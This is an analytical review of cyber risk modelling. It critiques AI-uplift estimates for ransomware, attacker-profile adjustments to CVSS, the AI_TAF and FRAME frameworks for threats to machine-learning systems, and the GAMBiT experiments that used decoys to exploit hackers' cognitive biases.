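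The human experts also disagreed more about quantities than about probabilities, partly because probabilities can't exceed 100%. But their disagreement over quantities also grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. The workshop discussion suggests that they had different views of criminals as well as of AI. Some thought easier hacking would bring in new gangs. Others replied that the main barrier to entry isn't technical: the ransomware group LockBit, for example, asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin, and victims are more likely to fear a gang with a known name.

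Some individual answers were odd. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the baseline, apparently without noticing, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI. Experts whose answers were far from the group's average also didn't reliably give wider ranges. The correlation between distance and range width averaged 0.38 and varied from 0.08 to 0.8 depending on the expert.

The simulated experts agreed with one another more than the human experts did, perhaps because all five were the same language model with different instructions. They also sometimes predicted less uplift from an AI that could solve a harder task, even though they were told it could also solve the easier ones.

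The comparison shows that simulated experts are a reasonable substitute for human experts on the technical steps, at least in this scenario, but a poor one on how many people attack and how often. Those two factors depend most on attackers' decisions, and in eight of the nine scenarios the estimates for them come from simulated experts alone. The comparison does not show which group was more accurate, because nobody has checked either set of estimates against what real gangs achieved. People can overestimate uplift, as forecasters did in the laboratory trial with novices.

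### Which human factors can change the estimate

An analyst can test how the ransomware model treats human factors by changing one at a time. The table starts from the illustrative loss of $564 million with saturated AI.

| Change | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|
| None | $564m |
| No new gangs join (10 instead of 18) | $313m |
| Gangs make no extra attempts (200 instead of 250) | $451m |
| Companies fix flaws faster, and break-ins succeed 40% of the time instead of 77% | $293m |
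| Victims stop paying ransoms, and gangs carry on as before | $452m |
| Victims stop paying ransoms, and half the gangs quit | $226m |

The model can produce every number in this table, but only the fourth change, which alters only ransom payments, requires no further assumption about how people would behave. For the others, the analyst has to decide how many gangs join or quit, how often they attack or how companies respond, and enter the result by hand.

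The researchers fix the attackers' motive when they choose a scenario. The ransomware gangs want money, but the network does not connect their income to the number of gangs, so the model would have the same number even if victims stopped paying and income fell to zero. The researchers estimated that each gang would collect about $2.1 million a year, or perhaps $150,000 per member after costs. They compared this with a Russian cybersecurity professional's salary of $30,000, but only to check that the baseline was plausible.

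A commenter raised this problem on SaferAI's forum post *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, asking whether the number of attacks would "skyrocket" if they became very profitable, and whether companies that lost too much money would improve their defences. The reply agreed, but argued that asking experts for the total risk directly might be no better, because they would have to work out all these reactions in their heads, and experts often interpret even narrow questions differently. This is a fair defence of estimating the risk in parts, but the model could still include an arrow from profit to the number of actors, although somebody would have to estimate the strength of that effect.

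Deterrence enters the model only through the experts' judgement. In the workshop, they discussed whether gangs would want to carry out many more attacks if that made them easier to catch, and the team notes that this was "hard to take into account". According to the baseline sources, the number of ransomware groups that listed victims rose from 43 to 68 after police disrupted LockBit in 2024. Some of the criminals may have regrouped under new names, in which case a model that simply subtracted LockBit's attacks would have overestimated the benefit of the disruption.

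The models leave out defenders' responses. Murray and colleagues expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders do, and they hold the victim's level of security constant. Holding security constant may be reasonable for the first months after a new AI appears. Over several years, it would probably overstate the loss, since a fivefold increase in ransomware costs would give companies and their insurers a strong reason to act.

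The team also leaves out AI developers' safeguards, assuming that attackers can use an AI's full abilities by getting around its restrictions or altering a model they have downloaded. It suggests multiplying the estimate by the probability that attackers gain this access. That probability should apply only to the loss that AI adds, because the gangs would still attack without it. If safeguards prevented half the increase from $104 million to $564 million, the expected loss would be $334 million.

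Operator error has a large effect on the baseline, but the model has no separate variable for it. To estimate the number of attempts, the team cites a figure that 10% of devices may remain unpatched four months after a fix is available, which suggests that gangs won't run short of victims. Its evidence for the individual steps includes the share of backups that fail during recovery (58%) and the limited staff that smaller companies have to respond to security alerts. This shortage helps explain why attackers have a 50% chance of running malicious code. If a company hired people to watch its alerts at night and the chance fell to 25%, its expected loss would halve. But the model can't calculate how tired staff, a flood of false alarms or trust in an automated detector would change that 50%.

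The extortion step depends on people more than any other step, and its indicator fits least well. Neither benchmark tests persuasion, so the team used Cybench performance as the indicator for the chance that a victim pays, partly because strong encryption might strengthen a gang's position in negotiations. Many of the human experts found it hard to judge what success on Cybench's puzzles implied for negotiating. Some expected AI to help gangs write convincingly in English, while others thought company policy and professional negotiators would matter more.

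### Using and updating the numbers

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They consider the results illustrative and better suited to comparing risks and deciding which to tackle first. Comparisons also need care, because the simulated experts' narrower ranges made the decreases in two scenarios larger. The step-by-step estimates may be more useful than the totals. A security team that disagrees with the 50% estimate for running malicious code can replace it with a figure from its own tests and see how much the estimated loss changes.

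The 2025 level is now out of date, but the experts' estimates cover more capable AI too, so an analyst can enter newer benchmark results without holding another workshop. Once an AI solves every task, however, the benchmarks can't measure further progress, and the model's estimate stops rising. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (September 2026), a paper from a workshop on the subject, still described Cybench and BountyBench as the main indicators for the cyber models.

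New benchmark scores would update only part of the model. Much of the baseline data covers the two or three years before the report, and gangs' methods and ransom payments can change greatly from year to year. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that developers regularly revise their threat models to reflect how criminals are using AI in practice and whether the balance between attackers and defenders has changed.

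Another approach is to model fewer steps in more depth. *Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms*, by the research organisation GovAI, examines malicious programs that spread by themselves and destroy data. It identifies the main bottleneck as writing an exploit that works on widely used software, gives the attacker extensive control and spreads without anybody clicking on anything. If that is right, analysts can concentrate on whether AI can write such exploits, and careless clicks by staff hardly matter. They would still have to estimate how many people want to release a worm that may also damage their own side's computers. GovAI surveyed experts and forecasters for a pilot study in 2025, before the release of the more advanced model Claude Mythos, so their answers may need updating.

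## Adding attacker profiles to risk scores

Murray and colleagues needed 50 estimates from each expert to model a single scenario. A security team that learns of a dozen software flaws a week can't collect that many estimates for each one, so many teams use a quick severity score to decide what to fix first. Some researchers have tried to make these scores more realistic by adding a profile of the likely attacker.

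### What CVSS measures

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a software flaw from 0 to 10. Scores from 7 to 8.9 are "high", and scores of 9 or more are "critical". FIRST, the industry body that maintains the system, released version 4.0 in 2023, but the proposal below uses version 3.1. That version has three groups of metrics. Base metrics describe the flaw itself and are the same for every company. Temporal metrics cover things that change over time, such as whether someone has published code for attacking the flaw. Environmental metrics let a company adjust the score for its own systems.

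The score adds two parts together. Impact is the damage to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data or services. Exploitability reflects how hard the flaw is to use:

**Exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction**

Each term after 8.22 is a weight below 1. The attack vector is how close the attacker has to be to the target, for example across the internet or on the machine itself. Privileges are the access rights the attacker needs beforehand, and user interaction is whether somebody else has to do something, such as open a file.

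In terms of the four-factor formula, CVSS covers parts of the probability of success and the harm, but leaves out the number of actors and attempts. Suppose the invoice company has a flaw rated 9.8 in a label-printing program that no criminal has attacked, and one rated 6.5 in email software that the invoice ring breaks into every week. The company should probably fix the second flaw first, despite its lower score.

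### Adjusting the score for the attacker

Kioskli and Polemi (2022), in *Estimating Attackers’ Profiles Results in More Realistic Vulnerability Severity Scores*, object that CVSS assumes a highly skilled attacker, which pushes small companies into buying protection they can't afford. They expect a small games company to face sophisticated attackers and a local fashion shop to face basic ones. Their profile has 24 traits:

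| Category | Traits |
|---|---|
| Personality | Extraversion, conscientiousness, openness, cognition |
| Social and behavioural | Social exposure, unconventional relationships, not talkative, manipulative |
| Technical | Penetration testing, forensics, programming, computing power |
| Motivation | Political, personal, social or cultural, philosophical |
| Trigger | Vulnerable assets, human errors, malfunctions, maintenance problems |
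| Soft skills | Attention to detail, not afraid to try, analytical thinking, problem solving |

An attacker with more than 96% of the traits in each category is "sophisticated". The other types are "experienced" (80–95%), "moderate" (21–79%), "basic" (5–20%) and "insufficient" (under 5%). Read literally, this scale gives odd results, because a spy agency with a purely political motive has only one of the four motives (25%) and could rate no higher than moderate, however skilled its staff. The invoice ring's motive, money, isn't on the list unless it counts as "personal", and the triggers mostly describe the victim rather than the attacker.

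The evidence that these traits matter is thin, as Kioskli and Polemi acknowledge. In one survey they cite, of 235 online workers, disinhibition accounted for about 14% of the variation in computer crime (a correlation of 0.37) and narcissism for 7%. Even a strong correlation would only help predict who commits computer crime, not whether that person could exploit a particular flaw.

After analysts choose an attacker type, they use it to set two environmental metrics, privileges required and user interaction. For a sophisticated or experienced attacker, they set both to "none". For a moderate attacker, they set privileges required to "low" and user interaction to "required". For a basic or insufficient attacker, they leave both "not defined", on the grounds that this person can't exploit the flaw alone.

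The worked example is a flaw that requires access to the machine, extensive privileges and another user's involvement. Kioskli and Polemi report only the three adjusted scores, but the standard CVSS formula gives the score before adjustment:

| Case | Complexity | Privileges | User interaction | Exploitability | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base score | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.6 | 4.7 | 5.8 |
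| Basic attacker | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 1.1 | 4.7 | 6.3 |
| Moderate attacker | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 1.5 | 4.7 | 6.7 |
| Sophisticated attacker | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 2.5 | 4.7 | 7.9 |

(The attack vector's weight is 0.55 throughout. Because this flaw can affect other parts of the system, CVSS multiplies the sum of exploitability and impact by 1.08, then rounds up.)

A sophisticated attacker therefore moves the flaw from "medium" to "high". The rise from 5.8 to 6.3 comes from rating the attack's complexity as low instead of high, which applies to all three attackers, and not from the attacker's profile. CVSS uses the base value when a metric is "not defined", so the company would also get 6.3 if it made the complexity change and ignored attackers. For this flaw, a profile can raise the score but can't lower it, although profiles were meant to spare small companies unnecessary expense.

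The fashion shop's score is also hard to interpret. The basic attacker supposedly can't exploit the flaw alone, yet the flaw still scores 6.3 because CVSS adds exploitability to impact. If it multiplied them, an attack that nobody could carry out would score zero.

A larger problem appears when a company uses the method to rank several flaws. Take a second flaw that is the same as the first except that it needs no privileges and no user's help:

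| Expected attacker | Flaw that needs privileges and a user's help | Flaw that needs neither |
|---|---|---|
| Not considered | 6.3 | 7.9 |
| Basic | 6.3 | 7.9 |
| Moderate | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Sophisticated | 7.9 | 7.9 |

The second flaw is easier to exploit, but a company that expects moderate or sophisticated attackers would give both flaws the same score because the profile overwrites the metrics on which they differ. The second flaw also scores higher against a basic attacker than against a moderate one, which is the reverse of what Kioskli and Polemi intend.

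The idea behind the adjustment is reasonable, because a skilled attacker may be able to get administrator rights through another weakness and would then find the first flaw almost as easy to use as the second. But the chance of this depends on the company's other weaknesses, and an analyst could estimate it separately without changing the flaw's score.

### A proposal for AI systems

Kioskli, Ramfos and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing AI System Security*, extended the approach to attacks on machine learning, such as poisoning a model's training data or crafting inputs that it will misread. They borrow a model of behaviour from the researcher B. J. Fogg, whose book *Tiny Habits* is about how people change their routines. They state it as a product:

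**Likelihood of a behaviour = motivation × ability × trigger**

A trigger is whatever prompts the person to act, such as noticing a weakness in a system. Suppose an analyst scores each factor from 0 to 1 and gives the invoice ring 0.9 for motivation, 0.5 for ability and 0.8 for a trigger. The product is 0.36. If banks start reversing suspect transfers and the ring's motivation falls to 0.1, the product falls to 0.04. This drop is much more plausible than the one-point drop in OWASP's average. But the analyst can't treat 0.36 as a probability until someone checks it against how often such groups attack.

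To find values for attackers and defenders, Kioskli and colleagues propose four steps:

1. Run "cyber-social exercises", in which potential attackers and defenders take part in simulated attacks and give face-to-face interviews. Researchers use the results to build profiles covering personality, social behaviour, technical awareness, motivation and triggers.
2. Train machine-learning models on data from the exercises to produce "digital clones", simulated attackers that imitate how the participants made decisions.
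3. Have a chatbot question the security officers who defend the AI system, to learn what they are capable of and which parts of the business matter most.
4. Combine the attackers' and defenders' profiles with the system's known weaknesses to estimate the risk, add protections, and repeat until the risk is acceptable.

The third step is useful because it assesses what the particular people on duty can do, which the standard frameworks rarely cover. But officers may overrate themselves in an interview, so a short test with some planted attacks would give better evidence.

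The paper is a proposal and has no results. Like the uplift trials, the clones rely on volunteers, who are not criminals and don't risk arrest. A clone might copy the volunteers perfectly and still fail to predict what the invoice ring would do. Researchers could test how well clones copy volunteers by checking whether they predict the choices of participants left out of the training data. To test how well clones predict criminals' choices, researchers would need records of real attacks.

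### AI_TAF: comparing the team with the attacker

A later framework includes ratings of both sides in a full risk calculation. Seralidou, Kioskli and colleagues (2025), in *AI_TAF*, describe a way to assess threats to an AI system's trustworthiness, which includes its fairness and robustness as well as its security. Assessors begin with a familiar product:

**Risk = threat × vulnerability × impact**

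Each factor runs from 1 to 5. The threat rating depends on how often the event happens and reaches its maximum at twice a year, so a company that received 200 doctored invoices a year would get the same rating as one that received two. The vulnerability rating depends on the share of recommended protections that are missing. A product of the factors of 76 or more is a very high risk, 51–75 is high, 25–50 is medium and anything lower is low.

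Assessors then make up to two adjustments for people. First, they use a questionnaire to rate the team responsible for the system as low, medium, substantial, high or very high on qualities such as ethics, resilience, collaboration and technical skill. The risk drops one level if the team rates medium or better and rises one level if it rates low. The second adjustment is optional and requires good intelligence about attackers. Assessors use another questionnaire to rate the likely adversary's sophistication, then compare it with the team's rating. The risk rises one level if the adversary rates higher and drops one level if the team does.

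The cut-off for the first adjustment is generous. A "medium" rating lowers the risk by one level, the same as a "very high" rating, even though "medium" is the second-lowest rating and describes a team with "significant gaps".

AI_TAF's comparison of the team with the adversary resembles the one in Open FAIR, but Open FAIR puts the attacker and the defence on the same percentile scale. AI_TAF rates the attacker on sophistication and the team on traits such as ethics and openness to innovation, so a "high" team may not be able to stop a "high" attacker. The penalty is also the same whether the team is one level behind the attacker or four.

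The worked example is a customer-service chatbot at a small online shop. Its one administrator has a high rating, and previous attackers were very sophisticated. Under the rules, the two adjustments should cancel out: the risk falls by a level because the administrator is good, then rises again because the attackers are better. The published results are different:

| Threat to the chatbot | Threat × vulnerability × impact | Level before adjustment | Final level under the rules | Published final level |
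|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulated inputs | 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 | Very high | Very high | Very high |
| Poisoned training data | 5 × 3 × 4 = 60 | High | High | Very high |
| Evading the model's checks | 4 × 5 × 2 = 40 | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Copying the model | 2 × 4 × 4 = 32 | Medium | Medium | Very high |
| Recovering private training data | 1 × 4 × 4 = 16 | Low | Low | Medium |
| Bias from training data | 1 × 5 × 4 = 20 | Low | Low | Medium |
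| Overloading | 2 × 5 × 3 = 30 | Medium | Medium | Substantial |

The products in the table use the ratings that the paper assigns at each earlier stage. Its summary table changes two of them without explanation and labels a score of 32 "very high", although the scale makes it medium. (The low risks stay low if "very low", which the summary uses but the scale lacks, counts as a level.)

These discrepancies affect what the shop would do. Its policy is to deal with very high risks now, put off high ones until next year and accept the rest. According to the published table, it should act on three threats now, but under the framework's own rules it would act on one, postpone another and accept the third. The example is meant to show how much human ratings can change the result, but most of the differences come from errors in applying the scales.

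Seralidou and colleagues describe the scoring as heuristic and leave pilots in real projects to future work. Much of the same team then turned the ratings into an online tool, which they describe in *trustSense* (Kioskli, Fotis and colleagues, 2025). The tool has questionnaires for AI developers, AI users and security staff. In a fourth questionnaire, investigators rate an attacker's persistence, adaptability, expertise and resources using evidence from real or simulated incidents, which is an improvement on guessing the attacker's personality from the victim's industry.

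The team reports refining the tool through pilot studies and expert advice. In workshops, people from healthcare, media, shipping and cybersecurity checked the questions for clarity, relevance and completeness, which led to changes in the wording and scoring. Such checks make different people more likely to understand a question the same way. To test whether the scores predict incidents, researchers would need to follow teams for a year or two and see whether those with high ratings had fewer or less costly ones.

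### FRAME: rating what an attacker can reach

Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025), in *FRAME*, take a more technical approach. Their method ranks dozens of attacks on a particular machine-learning system. The system's owner chooses one threat actor, such as an employee or a customer, and fills in a questionnaire, and software does the rest. For an attack that works only through digital inputs, the score is:

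**Score = 10 × feasibility × success rate × impact**

An attack with a feasibility of 0.8, a success rate of 90% and an impact of 0.8 would score about 5.8. If the attacker could also act physically, for example by putting a sticker on a road sign to fool a car's camera, the software would combine the two chances of success.

The feasibility rating comes from 18 questions. Some are about the attacker's access, such as how easily they can alter the training data or send inputs to the model, and how much they can learn from its responses. Others concern the attacker's knowledge of the model and its data. The rest cover the owner's practices, including how often the team retrains the model and how carefully they check incoming data. The software multiplies the answers relevant to each attack, so one impossible condition rules the attack out.

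Shapira and colleagues describe this as an evaluation of the attacker's skills and resources, but none of the questions is directly about skill, money or motive. Like NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the questionnaire mostly measures access. If an amateur and a spy agency could both email the invoice assistant, they might get similar scores, unless the owner thought the agency could find out more about the model.

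A later step removes some of the remaining difference between attackers. The software takes the logarithm of each feasibility rating and rescales the results so that the least feasible attack gets 0 and the most feasible gets 1. For example, ratings of 0.02, 0.08 and 0.32 for three attacks become 0, 0.5 and 1. A weaker attacker who found every attack half as feasible would have ratings of 0.01, 0.04 and 0.16, which also become 0, 0.5 and 1. An owner can still use the scores to rank one actor's attacks, but they are unsuitable for working out which of two actors is more dangerous.

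The success rates come from academic papers published since 2010. A language model extracted the figures, and the researchers checked 50 records by hand, giving them an average accuracy of 0.8. Measured rates are better than guesses, but these come from experiments, and attacks that work are more likely to be published. The invoice ring may do much worse, or may never try the attack.

The team tested the method on six working systems, including an email malware filter and a model that ranks product reviews for an online marketplace. For the review model, the imagined attacker posed as a buyer. The highest-scoring threat, at 5.98, was that he would post many versions of a review and learn from their positions on the page how to get a misleading one to the top. The system's owners agreed with this ranking because they cared most about the marketplace's credibility.

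Owners of all six systems broadly agreed with the rankings. Three specialists in attacks on machine learning rated the method's overall accuracy at 9 out of 10 on average. They rated the scores of individual top-ranked attacks 9.2 for accuracy and 8.9 for relevance. But the specialists discussed each case as a group after seeing the software's answers, which makes agreement more likely. In a stronger test, each specialist would have ranked the attacks before seeing those answers. Even that test would have measured agreement with experts, not with what attackers do.

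The specialists did suggest bringing in more of the attacker's point of view by adding one question about how many queries an attack needs, since an attacker who sends thousands is more likely to get caught.

### Are the adjusted scores more accurate?

Kioskli and Polemi call their scores more realistic because the scores differ between attackers. This shows only that the scores depend on the attacker's profile, which would be true even if the profile used traits irrelevant to risk. To show that the new scores are more accurate, researchers have to compare them with real attacks.

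In *Comparing Vulnerability Severity and Exploits Using Case-Control Studies* (2014), Allodi and Massacci compared the CVSS scores of software flaws with records of real attacks. They found that fixing a flaw just because it had a high CVSS score was no better than choosing flaws at random. Published attack code was a better guide, and the presence of an exploit on criminal markets was the best of the three.

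This result supports Kioskli and Polemi's complaint that severity scores mislead companies, but it suggests a different remedy. The useful information was about what attackers were trading, which analysts could collect without knowing anything about the attackers' personalities. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which FIRST also maintains, follows this approach, using data on past exploitation to estimate the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days.

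A profile could still add something, because EPSS gives one probability for everyone and a fashion shop may face different attackers from a games company. A fair test would be simple to design. Suppose 1,000 flaws affect companies in one industry, attackers exploit 50 of them during the following year, and a typical company has time to fix 100. A random choice would include about five of the exploited flaws. If choosing by plain CVSS score included six and choosing by profile-adjusted score included 20, the profile would be well worth adding. If the adjusted scores also led to six, the profile would have changed the order of the list without helping the company fix more of the exploited flaws. The test should also include EPSS, since a company can look up its estimates for free.

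I expect the 2022 version to do badly on this test when the likely attackers are sophisticated, because it gives the same score to flaws that differ in how easy they are to exploit.

 The method's treatment of basic attackers would at least do no harm, because it leaves those metrics alone.

The same test is harder to run for attacks on AI systems because MITRE's ATLAS mixes demonstrations with real attacks, so it can't be used as a record of what criminals choose to do. A company with good logs could run a small version by using FRAME or AI_TAF to rank the attacks it expects, then comparing that list with the attacks it receives over the next year.

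### Errors by the assessors

All these methods also depend on who fills in the ratings. Allodi, Cremonini and colleagues (2018), in *The Effect of Security Education and Expertise on Security Assessments*, measured how accurately people with different levels of security training and experience rated software flaws using CVSS version 3. Individual differences affected accuracy more than formal education or years of work did. A person's combination of skills, including knowledge of the system being rated, mattered more than specialisation. A company therefore can't assume that its most senior analyst will give the most accurate scores.

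A small mistake in rating an attack can change the risk score as much as the attacker's profile does. In Kioskli and Polemi's example, replacing a sophisticated attacker with a moderate one lowers the score from 7.9 to 6.7. Keeping the sophisticated attacker but wrongly rating the attack's complexity as high would also give 6.7. A mistake only about user interaction would give 7.1.

Attacker profiles add judgments that an analyst can get wrong. The analyst has to judge 24 traits of someone they have probably never met, and a mistake could put the attacker in the wrong category and change two metrics at once. Before adopting such a method, a company could have several analysts separately score the same flaw using the same description of an attacker. If their scores differed by more than 1.2 points, which is the gap between a moderate and a sophisticated attacker, the choice of analyst would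 affect the score more than the difference between those two types of attacker.

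## Experiments on attackers' biases and adaptation

An attacker profile describes what someone is like, but an analyst also has to predict what that person will do. Many security models predict this by assuming that the attacker always chooses the best available option. In a typical "security game", a defender divides a limited budget among several targets, and the attacker sees how it was divided and attacks the target with the highest expected gain.

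The assumption is convenient because the analyst only has to find the best option. But *Learning Attacker's Bounded Rationality Model in Security Games* (2021) points out that it may not hold for real terrorists, thieves, poachers and hackers, who often have partial knowledge, vague goals and biased judgement. The alternative is to assume bounded rationality, meaning that limited information, time and mental effort lead people to choices that depart from the best available option.

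### A formula for imperfect choices

Researchers often model bounded rationality with quantal response, in which an attacker probably picks the better option but sometimes doesn't:

**Probability of option i = exp(λUᵢ) ÷ sum of exp(λUⱼ) over all options j**

Uᵢ is what option i is worth to the attacker, and exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. The parameter λ (lambda) measures how consistently the attacker picks the better option. At λ = 0 he chooses at random, and as λ grows he comes closer to always choosing the best option.

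Suppose the invoice ring can attack the company's payment system or its customer list, and every attack succeeds. In units of $100,000, the payment system is worth 3 to the ring, and an attack on it costs the company 10. The list is worth 1 to the ring, and an attack on it costs the company 2. At λ = 1, the payment system scores exp(3), or 20.1, and the list scores exp(1), or 2.7. The ring therefore attacks the payment system with probability 20.1 ÷ 22.8, or 88%, and the company's expected loss is 88% × 10 + 12% × 2, or about 9.0 ($900,000).

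| Attacker | Chance of attacking payments | Expected loss per attack |
|---|---|---|
| Random (λ = 0) | 50% | 6.0 |
| λ = 0.5 | 73% | 7.8 |
| λ = 1 | 88% | 9.0 |
| λ = 2 | 98% | 9.9 |
| Perfectly rational | 100% | 10.0 |

The value of λ has no meaning without the units. If the analyst measured the ring's gains in dollars, λ would have to be 0.00001 to describe the same behaviour as λ = 1 here.

Quantal response treats mistakes as random and more common when two options are nearly equal, whereas a bias pushes people in a particular direction. The survey *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games* (2016) describes a variant of quantal response that replaces each target's expected value with a subjective one, which can account for attackers who consistently overweight, for example, the size of the reward. Researchers have proposed several other models and don't agree on which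 fits people best.

Azim and Abdallah (2024), in *A Quantal Response Analysis of Defender-Attacker Sequential Security Games*, applied the formula to the mistakes of a defender who splits a budget between two sites. They proved that the defender's chance of choosing the best split never falls as λ rises, and left the effects of an attacker's mistakes to future work. (Their printed formula for the attacker has a minus sign before λ, which would make him prefer the worse target, so it is probably an error.) Their evidence consists of proofs and numerical simulations, which don't provide an estimate of λ for real criminals.

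### The GAMBiT experiments

The GAMBiT project, funded by a US intelligence research agency, tested whether a defender could provoke mistakes in human hackers. *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)* (Beltz, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes 61 people who passed a test of hacking skill and then spent two eight-hour days attacking a simulated small business. Each participant had a separate copy of the network, with 38 virtual machines. Thirteen of these machines formed the only complete route to the most valuable data.

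The researchers planted decoys, called "triggers", to provoke particular biases. The table shows the five triggers that participants encountered most often, with counts from a group of 19.

| Bias | Trigger | Met it | Interacted with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost: persisting because of effort already spent | Password-protected decoy | 18 | 10 |
| Loss aversion: weighing losses more heavily than equal gains | Note offering risky login details | 17 | 12 |
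| Confirmation bias: holding to a belief despite contrary evidence (also sunk cost) | Altered command that closed the hacker's session | 14 | 8 |
| Base-rate neglect: ignoring how common something is | Fake administrator accounts | 13 | 9 |
| Availability: favouring what comes easily to mind | Files with eye-catching names | 10 | 6 |

The fake accounts had names ending in "-adm" and belonged to a group that normally has administrator rights, but the researchers had removed those rights. A careful hacker could check an account's rights with a simple command before trying to use it. The note offered a choice between login details that might work immediately and a slower but more reliable attack.

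Nineteen people faced triggers in the summer of 2024, 20 attacked the same network without triggers that winter, and 22 more faced revised triggers in early 2025. *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiments* (Beltz, Doty and colleagues, 2025), which describes the dataset, reports 20 people in the last group. The last two groups are the fairest to compare because the researchers recruited them together. But the researchers don't describe random assignment, and the groups took part at different times, so the triggers may not explain all of the difference.

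| Measure | Without triggers | With triggers | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands aimed at machines on the route | 67.8% | 49.5% | 0.003 |
| Depth reached in the network | Deeper | Shallower | 0.0495 |
| Security alerts on one early machine | Fewer | More | 0.0381 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the triggers had no effect. The diversion of commands is the strongest result. One sentence in the paper gives the opposite direction for this effect, but the reported averages make the direction clear. The published averages and standard deviations imply a 95% interval of roughly 6 to 31 percentage points for the difference, so the triggers may have diverted anywhere from a little to nearly a third of the hackers' effort. The effect also varied with the hackers' skill.

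The result for depth is much weaker. Its p-value is just below the usual cut-off of 0.05, and the team ran many tests, which made it more likely that at least one would fall below the cut-off by chance. Most participants also never got past the second of the network's 12 levels. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the hackers a company should worry about most, those skilled enough to reach its valuable data.

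An analyst can't turn the diversion directly into a lower probability of success. The hackers with triggers spent about a quarter less of their effort on the route, but a criminal with a month to spare might take longer and still get the data.

### Did the triggers work through biases?

The altered network probably wasted hackers' effort, but it is less clear that biases were the reason, because the control network had no decoys. Even an unbiased hacker might spend time on a note that seems to contain a password. Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving a control group equally plausible decoys that don't exploit any bias.

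The results for individual triggers were inconclusive. People who encountered the fake administrator accounts did not interact with such accounts significantly more or try to gain extra rights sooner. The altered command produced no visible increase in attempts to reconnect. Three of the four triggers on one machine seemed to raise the number of security alerts, but the password-protected decoy seemed to lower it, so that decoy might keep a hacker busy while also making him harder to detect.

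The project's use of loss aversion is also inconsistent. The note's designers expected loss-averse hackers to take the risky shortcut, because the slow route would feel like a loss of time. But the software that estimated hackers' biases inferred loss aversion from a preference for safer actions. A hacker who ignored the shortcut and worked carefully could therefore get a high score for the bias the note was meant to exploit.

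Another part of the software looked for availability bias by checking whether hackers attacked accounts with names like "admin". Beltz and colleagues acknowledge that this check overestimates the bias, since real administrator accounts often have such names and attacking them is sensible.

The evidence that hackers have biases is stronger than the evidence that these triggers exploit them. Beltz and colleagues cite a separate study of 111 cyber experts, which built classic psychological tasks into realistic security problems and found that 81% of the biases known from earlier research also appeared in that setting. This is evidence against the idea that technical training removes ordinary errors of judgement.

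### Detecting ambiguity aversion

A defender that could detect an intruder's biases could choose decoys to exploit them. In *Detecting Ambiguity Aversion in Cyberattack Behavior to Inform Cognitive Defense Strategies*, Carney, Hans and colleagues (2025) tried to detect ambiguity aversion, a preference for known odds over unknown ones, in the GAMBiT data. In the classic test of this bias, people bet on the colour of a ball drawn from one of two urns. The first holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the second holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. Most people prefer the first urn whichever colour they bet on. A hacker might similarly prefer to attack a well-documented server rather than an unfamiliar in-house program.

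The researchers used a language model to turn participants' notes and network records into a sequence of attack techniques. A second model then estimated how likely each action was to reflect ambiguity aversion, based on signs such as how new the technique or target was to the hacker. Its 1,583 estimates for 29 participants averaged 0.21. Estimates from an existing model of loss aversion averaged 0.44 for the same data.

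Carney and colleagues did not validate the inferred trait independently. They compared their model only with the loss-aversion model, which nobody had checked against a direct measure of the trait either. They call their model more "decisive" because 15% of its estimates were above 0.5 and none of the other model's were, but that doesn't show the estimates are correct. The higher average for loss aversion also doesn't show that it explains more of the hackers' behaviour, as they conclude, since a model that gave everyone a score of 0.9 would have an even higher average without explaining any of that behaviour.

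The researchers call their settings exploratory and leave proper validation to future work. An easy first check would be to offer participants the urn bet before the hacking starts, then see whether those who avoid the unknown urn also get higher scores from the model. The researchers propose a harder test, which is to have a defence act on the scores and see whether hackers respond as predicted.

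A company would also have trouble using such a tool because it wouldn't have access to intruders' notes. *Quantifying Loss Aversion in Cyber Adversaries via LLM Analysis* (2025) has the same limitation, since it infers loss aversion from the GAMBiT participants' notes. It suggests extending the method to automatic network logs.

### How attackers respond to a defence over time

GAMBiT mostly compared averages over two days, which can hide how attackers adapt, since one who falls for a decoy on the first day may avoid it on the second. Suppose a hacker initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a set of passwords is fake, and that a login attempt fails three times as often with fake passwords as with real ones. His estimate should rise to 25% after one failure, 50% after two and 75% after three. A hacker with confirmation bias would change his mind more slowly, which would give the defender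 more time.

**Simulations.** *Bi-Level Game-Theoretic Planning of Cyber Deception for Cognitive Arbitrage* (Yang and Zhu, 2025) models an attacker who gradually realises that the defender is deceiving him. The defender's advantage shrinks the longer the attacker stays in the network. In a numerical example that draws on data from human hackers, choosing the right moment to switch decoys improved the defender's total reward by at least 40%. The model is useful for planning, but it isn't evidence that attackers learn at the speed it assumes, because the researchers chose the learning rule.

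Hammar (2024) notes in *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* that earlier automated defences with mathematical guarantees had been validated only by analysis or in simulation, so their practical usefulness was unproven. His method computes a defence in simulation and then tests it on a working copy of a company's network. This tests the software more realistically, although the attackers are still programs.

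*Bounded Reasoning* (Aref, Wei and Mandayam, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment on how people change their choices over repeated attacks, but it studied defenders, not attackers. In each of 40 rounds, 80 people chose one of six points to protect against a program that was learning where to attack. They were more likely to choose the same point again after a success than after a failure. Their average score was a poor summary of the game because the program attacked mostly at random in the early rounds. Automated defenders did better than people in rounds 11 to 20 and slightly worse in the last ten, but the study can't rule out chance as the cause of these differences.

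In GAMBiT, one participant who never got past the second level interacted with more triggers towards the end of the second day. The researchers suggest that fatigue and frustration may have made him more prone to bias, or that he hadn't found the triggers earlier. If fatigue was the reason, decoys might become more effective during a long attack, which is the opposite of what Yang and Zhu assume.

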